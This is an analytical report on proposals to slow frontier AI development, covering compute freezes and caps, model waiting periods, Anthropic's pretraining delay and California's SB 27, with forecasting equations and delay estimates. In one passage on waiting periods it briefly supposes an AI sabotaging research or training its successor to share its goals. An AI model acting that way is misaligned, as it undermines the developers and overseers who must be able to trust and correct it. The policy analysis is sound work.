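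People also have to agree on what the results mean. OpenAI promised in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt development until it had strong safeguards. Mowshowitz reported in August 2026 that the company had applied that label to its Astra model. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still planned to release it soon. A condition that lets the developer judge its own safeguards may therefore produce a very short pause, or none.

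Calero prefers a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. He would limit each company's total research compute and add a tax that increased as the company approached the limit. Final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so a limit on those runs alone would leave most experiments untouched. He would still limit final runs as a backstop. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely, and regulators could tighten the cap if new dangers appeared.

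This design lets researchers study stronger models while they prepare, and it gradually releases some of the unused progress. It is harder to enforce than a complete halt, because a company could disguise research as customer service. It would also restrain the leading companies first, so smaller ones could catch up. If legislators fixed the whole schedule in advance, they would still be guessing about future risks, though they could correct a small increase more easily than the sudden removal of every limit.

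The three designs can work together. Leicht recommends combining limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. A government could also use a short pause to set up the other rules. The law that imposes the pause could include a low cap that takes effect the day the pause ends. Developers could then resume work, but they could not immediately use everything they had saved up. If legislators failed to agree on what comes next, the cap would remain in place.

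## How far progress slows when computing power stops growing

How long a limit on compute could hold depends on how much research slows when developers cannot add chips. Three estimates of the resulting delay range from about one year to more than ten, mostly because they differ on when the restriction starts and whether AI agents can make up for the missing chips.

### Task length and the growth of compute

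Researchers often measure AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 50 percent reliability succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled roughly every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

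They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used in a training run, and A is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of that compute. A × C is therefore effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast methods improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant.

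The result follows in four steps:

1. Effective compute grows at the growth rate of C plus the growth rate of A. If a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε percent, then growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a rate of k × E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past discoveries lower it, because the easy ideas have gone.
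3. If E grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, and growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
4. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, then growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε, the ratio of their growth rates, must have been steady too. If it stays steady, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of time horizon, whose doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen. Going from one-day tasks (8 working hours) to one-month tasks (about 167 hours) takes 4.4 doublings, which would take 31 months at the old rate and 61 at the new one, a delay of about 2.6 years.

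To check that ε is steady, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used the same methods for its whole family but more compute for the bigger models. If the theory is right, time horizon plotted against compute should form a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. A single slope fitted 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. R² rose to 0.95 after correcting for differences in training data relative to model size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

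This is modest support, and the researchers do not call it decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattened slightly at the top. If this means that extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scales, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays than their main results suggest.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, not a legal limit. Under those plans, the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80 percent reliability on them seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers must do more of the work after the slowdown begins. In the version with diminishing gains, even one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability are delayed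 by seven years instead of two.

Compute growth might therefore slow without any law. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. On that estimate, OpenAI would get a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. More recently, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that growth at the top companies could still slow once they use a larger share of the world's chips. A legal freeze would add less delay if compute growth was about to slow anyway.

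The equations also give a rough estimate of progress if computing power stopped growing completely. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If E stops growing and β is 1, methods improve by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. After ten years they would be about 14 times as efficient, a gain that used to take two years. Training compute, which had been growing four- to fivefold a year, would contribute nothing. Ten years of frozen compute would bring only about one year's worth of ordinary progress, or about two years' worth if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much more slowly, with β at 0.25.

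Such a freeze would easily delay AI by most of a decade, but this result assumes that only experiments limit how fast methods improve. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption rules out software-driven acceleration, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. When they let methods depend on staff as well as experiments, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this version includes only human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. AI agents could add research labor much faster.

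The seven-month doubling time is also out of date. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 4 to 4.5 months. With a 4.5-month doubling time, halving compute growth would delay the step from one-day to one-month tasks by about 1.6 years instead of 2.6.

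Newer measurements are less reliable because the tests are now almost too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models had therefore probably passed the one-day mark by early 2026, but nobody can say precisely how fast they have improved since.

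### Freezing compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, gives labor a bigger role. In the model, people and AI agents use computing power to run experiments that improve methods, and better methods and larger training runs produce more capable AI. That AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments, which speeds up further improvements. One milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

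A 2026 run of the model used Kokotajlo's estimates at the time. It stopped the growth of both training compute and experiment compute, on two alternative dates:

| | No freeze | Freeze at the start of 2027 | Freeze at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Further time to superintelligence | 1.3 years | Well over 5 years | 4 years |

The earlier freeze delays the automated coder by about nine years, and the later freeze delays it by only about one year. Superintelligence arrives in 2031 without a freeze, after 2044 with the earlier freeze, and around 2035 with the later one.

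The date matters so much because a freeze takes no chips away. Developers can run as many experiments the day after it as the day before, so methods keep improving at nearly the same speed at first. The cost builds up over years, as developers go without the extra experiments that new chips would have made possible. A simplified version of the model's arithmetic shows how large the cost becomes:

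- Experiment compute grows about threefold a year, and the model expects this to slow to twofold by 2030. Ten times as much of it produces about 2.5 times as much useful research, so new chips raise research output by roughly 30 to 55 percent a year.
- Human labor grows about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold. A hundredfold increase produces perhaps three times as much useful research, so it adds only 10 to 20 percent a year.
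- New chips therefore account for about 70 percent of the growth in research. Without them, the improvement of methods eventually slows to about 30 percent of its former rate, but it averages about half over the first dozen years.
- Larger training runs supply about half of all progress, and a freeze ends that contribution at once. Half of the other half is left, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its old speed.

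At a quarter of the speed, the three years of work remaining in 2027 would take twelve years. By 2029, only about 1.2 years of work would remain, and developers would have roughly six to nine times as much compute for experiments as in 2027. If computing power stopped growing then, they would reach the milestone in 2.2 years instead of 1.2, before the lack of new chips had slowed their research much.

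The milestones now look much closer than they did in that run. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) separately forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when the automated coder would arrive if nothing slowed development. Lifland's median date was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029.

One of the methods behind these dates extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, that the speed-up beyond normal was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess over normal speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028. Two other methods, one based on time horizon and the other on company revenue, gave similar dates.

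In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and devised the time-horizon measure, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers.

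Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Every forecaster in the group then expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

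If these forecasts are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come less than a year before AI took over AI research. It would resemble the 2029 freeze in the earlier run, and might delay that milestone by about a year instead of nine. If Congress took until 2028 to pass a freeze, it could come too late to affect the milestone.

There is good reason to be cautious about the new dates, because less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration the group now thinks is happening. The group had not settled on an explanation for the mistake. A model that was so wrong about the present could also be wrong about the effect of a freeze. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and put the near-complete automation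 of AI research in late 2032. If that date is closer to the truth, a freeze in early 2027 would start almost six years before the milestone and could still delay it by a decade.

### Cutting research compute tenfold

A strict cap on research compute would leave developers with fewer chips for research than they already use. In another calculation with the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs.

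The older version of the model handled such a cut poorly because it multiplied all the compute a developer had ever used for training by the efficiency of the developer's current methods. If modelers reduced that total tenfold, the developer's best AI system instantly became much worse, as if the company had deleted it. If they left the total alone, each new method also improved training runs that had finished years earlier, so the cut seemed to have little effect. In August the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the leading developer's training run, partly to predict the effects of policies like this one.

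The new version uses two equations:

dQ/dt = T × S

growth of S = R / S^β

Q is the effective compute that has gone into the best model, T is the training compute a developer uses each year, and S is the efficiency of the developer's methods. R is research output before adjusting for the growing difficulty of new ideas. As before, β measures that growing difficulty.

Capability grows at the rate T × S / Q. When T falls to a tenth, progress at first slows to a tenth of its previous rate. The rate then partly recovers, because methods (S) keep improving while Q barely grows. The recovery ends when Q grows as fast as S, and from then on capabilities advance only as fast as methods improve.

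Methods improve more slowly too, because the cut also reduces research output by some factor f. At any given level of capability, the restricted developer has used less training compute than an unrestricted one and must have found better methods to compensate. It has therefore already used up more of the easy ideas. If N is the overall slowdown, its methods are 10/N times as efficient, and this makes the next discovery harder by a factor of (10/N)^β. So N = f × (10/N)^β, which rearranges to:

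N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If a tenfold cut reduces research output 2.5-fold, as the AI Futures Model roughly assumes, the formula gives these slowdowns:

| β (how fast ideas get harder to find) | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 7.9 times |
| Very large | 10 times |

When β is close to zero, researchers can always find another improvement to make up for the missing training compute, so progress slows only by f. When β is very large, better methods are almost impossible to find, so progress depends on training compute and slows by the full factor of ten.

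The biggest uncertainties are how fast methods are improving now and how much research depends on experiments. Estimates of the second come from asking AI researchers, whose answers vary. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which researchers expected to work only 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute. That would make f about 1.7 instead of 2.5 and, with β at 1, reduce the slowdown from a factor of 5 to about 4. But the model may underestimate the slowdown because it assumes a developer can keep training the same AI model forever. Some advances require training a new one from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the chips.

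The factor of six compares a cut with a freeze. In both cases, compute and labor stop growing at a given milestone, but in a cut, compute also drops to a tenth. Compared with continued growth in compute, the slowdown is even larger. In the run with a 2029 freeze, work that would otherwise have taken 1.2 years took 2.2. If a tenfold cut made that stretch six times longer again, it would take about 13 years, with an 80 percent interval of about 8 to 18. This is a rough estimate because it combines results from two versions of the model, but it suggests that a deep cut could delay AI by a decade even at a point where a freeze would delay it by only a year.

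Even a deep cut in computing power may cause little delay if it comes late, because it slows only the work developers have left to do, and they keep the models they have already trained. One reader of the calculation used a similar method to estimate the effect of a 90 percent cut combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. The estimated delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years if these came early, but only six months if the final training run was nearly finished.

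### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

The calculations differ most on what happens when AI agents make research labor abundant. People who expect compute to remain a bottleneck argue that AI research is experimental, so even a million brilliant agents with plenty of ideas would need chips to find out which ones worked. Others think that so many agents would find ways to learn more from each experiment, or to make progress without experiments.

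Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this dispute with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

speed = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labor, both equal to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative, the speed of progress has a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), however much labor developers add. At zero there is no ceiling, and the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table holds compute constant and shows how much faster methods would improve with more labor:

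| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, based on American manufacturing, to argue that software-driven acceleration would soon run out. Forethought thinks the right figure for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

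- The economic studies cover cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changed about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many thousands.
- They measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- Over longer periods, firms reorganize to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. AI agents might do this in weeks.
- Better methods make experiments cheaper. When a method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a developer can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips.

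A skeptic can object to the last point that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that methods that use less compute do not make more of those possible. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. It argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential. This is a good argument against a strict need for huge experiments, but developers' total compute also grew greatly each year, which it would not do under a freeze.

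Some research by Epoch AI supports the skeptics. It distinguishes advances that help models of any size from those that help mostly large ones. Its example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019 that hardly helped the small models of the time but became important as models grew. Epoch AI also reports that a handful of these scale-dependent methods may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, part of what looks like progress in methods comes from growing compute and would disappear under a freeze. Better training data may explain much of the rest, and agents might be able to improve data without many large experiments. Forecasters have very little evidence about how to divide the gains among these causes.

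The acceleration at Anthropic provides some direct evidence of what happens when AI adds a lot of labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. If overall progress is twice as fast and training compute is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally and ρ is zero, labor must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Some of the easy ideas have also been used up, so she puts the figure at about ten. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

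Labor has therefore probably replaced some experiments already, but inefficiently, since ten times the labor has only doubled progress. This evidence isn't enough to determine ρ, because with ten times the labor, the table's results for different values of ρ differ by less than a factor of two, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. The results differ enormously with a thousand times the labor, but nobody has yet observed an increase that large.

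Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that chips account for more of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. After allowing for the extra experiments, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that limits on research compute would work better than METR's figure suggests. His argument depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which outsiders cannot easily check.

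Whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Forethought simulated what happens after AI fully automates AI research while compute stays constant. It assumes that ρ is zero and that labor grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, since better software means more and better AI researchers. Under those assumptions, the time software takes to double in efficiency changes with each doubling:

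next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

Here α is labor's share in research, λ measures how much of any extra effort remains useful after researchers duplicate one another's work, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r = λα/β is greater than 1. Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so acceleration is only a little more likely than not. It also expects automation to initially make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32.

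An eightfold speed-up lasting a year would bring eight years of software progress. Forethought assumes that software supplies half of all AI progress, so this would equal four years of progress overall. Its simulations gave about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. The 2025 analysis of bottlenecks is more cautious, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Forethought warns that these figures depend heavily on guesswork.

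Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to Forethought's, r would be around 0.1 to 0.2, which is below Forethought's range.

This difference has a large effect on how fast software improves during a freeze. Suppose software normally doubles in efficiency every three months, automation initially cuts this to 11 days, and λα is 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 3 percent less time than the last, so progress speeds up until methods approach their limits. With r at 0.4, each doubling takes 37 percent longer than the last, so software doubles about eight times in the first year, twice the usual number. With r at 0.15, each doubling takes more than three times as long as the last, so software doubles fewer than four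 times in the first year and almost stops improving after that.

In September, before METR's report came out, Naam argued in part that nobody could see signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that argument. But AI can double the speed of research for a while without producing self-sustaining growth, especially when the company is also adding chips, so Naam could still be right about what would happen under a freeze.

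The labor version of Whitfill and colleagues' equations shows what this means for a ten-year delay. Suppose a capability is three years away at the old pace, research compute would normally grow fourfold a year, and labor provides two-thirds of the input to new methods. The time to reach the capability then depends on how fast research labor grows:

| Yearly growth in research labor | Time without a freeze | Time with a freeze | Delay |
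|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (human staff only) | 3.0 years | 21 years | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 9.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 30-fold | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 1.3 years |

A freeze delays this capability by ten years only if research labor grows by less than about 2.2-fold a year. Cotra estimates that AI raised the effective labor of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, mostly within a year or so. If so, labor there has recently grown much faster than 2.2-fold a year. The real delay would be longer than the table's lower rows suggest, for two reasons. AI agents also run on chips, so under a freeze developers could run more of them only by making each one use less computing power or by moving chips from other uses. The equations also assume that ρ is zero. If it is −0.4, extra labor soon stops helping, and a freeze could cause a long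 delay even after AI had automated research.

If Forethought is right, freezing the growth of computing power after AI research is automated might delay advanced AI by only months or a few years, and a ten-year delay would require governments to act well before then. The effect of cutting research compute depends less on whether Forethought is right, because a cut takes chips from both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research.

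## How much delay the rules proposed in 2026 would bring

Most of the rules under discussion at the end of 2026 are milder than a tenfold cut in research compute, and the estimated delays range from two days to about a year. Nearly all of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which wants AI development to slow down and used its own AI Futures Model to calculate most of them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) comes from outside the project but uses the same model.

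Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose capping the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends a waiting period and describes two steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Lifland estimated the effects of all three measures. In California, Senator Josh Becker's bill SB 27 would combine a cap with a waiting period, and *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assesses how much time it might gain.

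| Measure | Who proposed it | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 15% on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About 1 year | Runaway AI progress | Companies could label capabilities research as something else |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Research continues with the previous model |
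| The same waiting period | Amodei | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | As above |
| Waiting period of 14 days, on trial | Anthropic | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | The same two milestones | It binds only one company |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | All other research continues |
| SB 27 | Senator Becker | A year or so, "quite optimistically" | AI development in general | It exempts smaller models |

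### Capping the research share

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would have to account for all of its chips:

1. The company logs every job, with the user, the type of chip, the time it took and the data or model involved.
2. People and AI tools sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work it has classed as harmless.
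4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In their made-up example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. Capping capabilities research at about 20 percent raises the customers' share to 51 percent. The company would do research more slowly but have much more computing power to sell.

A cap would slow research immediately because it would take chips away on the first day. Lowering research's share of this company's compute from 64 to 15 percent would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower, so by the same scaling a 4.3-fold cut would make it about three times slower. A threefold slowdown delays a milestone by twice the time that was left. If six months of work remained in January 2027, the delay would be about a year, which matches Larsen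 and Dean's estimate.

The slowdown would fade, however, because the cap limits a share of a company's compute and the total keeps growing. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes compute grows 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have as many chips for research after 17 months as it had before the cap. It could also buy chips for customers partly to raise its research allowance. Capping the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this.

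A 15 percent cap could also eliminate the American lead. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If both labs started with 64 percent of their compute in capabilities research and only the American lab obeyed the cap, it would have about four-fifths as much research compute as its rival.

Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version of their accounting would not hold up against companies determined to cheat. They worry most about research run on other companies' chips and capabilities work labeled as something else. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, and progress would slow by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3.

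### Amodei's waiting period

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei argues that AI companies need to "slow down enough" to get safely through the most dangerous stage of development. He wants legislation to cover risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development.

Amodei would slow AI development by requiring a waiting period for each significantly more capable model. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could later make it much longer. He wants to keep companies away from the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human understanding what was happening. He describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, and at the other end are routine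 jobs companies have used AI for for years, such as writing code to filter data.

Unlike a cap, a waiting period has almost no effect on its first day, because researchers keep using the model they already have and lose only the improvement the new one would bring. Suppose AI makes research twice as fast as it would be without it, and the extra speed doubles every five months. A two-month-old model would then provide about three-quarters of the newest model's extra speed, so research would be about 12 percent slower.

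The loss is much greater once AI does most of the research. If AI made research 20 times as fast and the extra speed doubled every month, researchers using a two-month-old model would get only a quarter of that extra speed, so research would run at about 6 times normal speed instead of 20. This overstates the loss somewhat, because the wait would also slow the doubling, but it shows why a rule with a trivial effect one year could have an important one the next.

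A waiting period also limits how often a new model can take over the work of building its successor. A 60-day wait allows this about six times a year, and a 14-day wait allows it about 26 times. The nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested in August would allow it once or twice a year.

Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the wait itself because each delayed model is also late in helping to build the next one. Still, the 60-day wait would add only about twice its own length to the whole route to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for in his first essay.

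Even these estimates of the delay are on the high side. Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades to its own researchers.

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods anyway, because they have most of their effect late in AI development. A fixed percentage cap gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, when the group thinks extra time is worth less. A long wait would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt there will be runaway AI progress have less reason to oppose the rule, because it would be a small burden if they were right.

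elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post from the same group, rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, to get an immediate slowdown and a brake on later acceleration.

Under either rule, auditors would need to know what a company's chips are doing. A company that promised not to use its newest model for research could still do so on chips nobody was monitoring. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives this as the main reason for setting up compute accounting before choosing a particular rule.

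The two-month estimate covers only the waiting period. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block unacceptably risky models, which could cause a much longer delay. The length of that delay would depend on officials' decisions about particular models, so forecasters can't calculate it from a fixed rule. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk reliably.

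### Postponing one training run

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical employees off capabilities work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

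Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement, though longer than the 14-day wait, will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) makes clear that the postponement does not cover the rest of the company's research. Researchers can keep running experiments, improving data and training existing models further, and they can use the chips that the postponed run would have occupied.

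The model that starts training in January will therefore benefit from six more weeks of research. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, they become about 16 percent more efficient in six weeks. Anthropic will get its next model later, but the model should be better than the November version would have been, and the company will be almost as far along as if it had not waited. Transferring staff might slow the company more than postponing the run, if those staff stay in their new jobs.

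OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a broader limit on pretraining. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other measures. Pachocki acknowledges that it would miss advances made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could manipulate the score, since a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

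### California's SB 27

Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lawmakers proposed a separate, temporary moratorium on self-improving AI the same day, KTVU reported in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

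SB 27 applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 1, 2027, they would face two limits:

- **A cap on research compute.** Training, experiments and AI research agents could together use only a set percentage of a developer's compute.
- **A waiting period.** For a set time after the last change to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the developer could test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety work, but could not use it to build better AI.

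The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting time blank. A 15 percent cap and a nine-month wait could slow companies considerably, while a 60 percent cap and a two-week wait would do very little. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a year or so of delay therefore rests on a hope about which numbers legislators will choose. Lifland and colleagues also advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, so they are not neutral.

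Lifland and colleagues object most to the exemption from both limits for models trained with 10²⁵ operations or less. They think a new model just under this threshold could probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. A company could then do its research with smaller models and largely avoid the waiting period, and perhaps the cap as well. The exemption would also cover more capable models over time. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would achieve as much as a run about 12 times larger using today's methods. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

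Verification would also come late. Companies would have to publish reports on how they divide their compute, but independent checks would not begin until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit companies before then either. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and his colleagues' dates are later that year. If they are right, companies would build such a system more than a year before anyone outside had to check their figures.

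Several smaller gaps could weaken the bill further. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and start-ups could do research with a big developer's newest model and pass on the results. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of global revenue if that is higher, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a single violation would cost $365 million a year, which a company with a research budget of many billions might be willing to pay.

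SB 27 could also become stricter from July 2027, when California's emergency services office could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the bill could seriously slow AI. He endorses it because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier.

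Even the planned start date is optimistic. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), which would leave less than three months to pass the bill. A federal law could also override it. Amodei opposes that and thinks federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

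### Checks from outside the AI Futures Project

The largest estimate in the table is for the AI Futures Project's own proposal, so it deserves the most scrutiny. Gould and Bostock's figures are close to Lifland's, which suggests that none of them made a serious mistake in applying the model. But their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

Whitfill and colleagues' equations provide a more independent check on the estimate for the cap. In these equations, capabilities depend on compute, so a permanent cut in compute delays capabilities by at most the time compute normally takes to grow by the same factor. For a 4.3-fold cut, that is about a year if compute grows four- to fivefold annually, or 17 months at ronbodkin's slower rate. These results support Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the equations leave out AI that speeds up its own development. They therefore cannot be used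 to test the estimates for waiting periods, because a waiting period delays progress only by keeping better AI from researchers.

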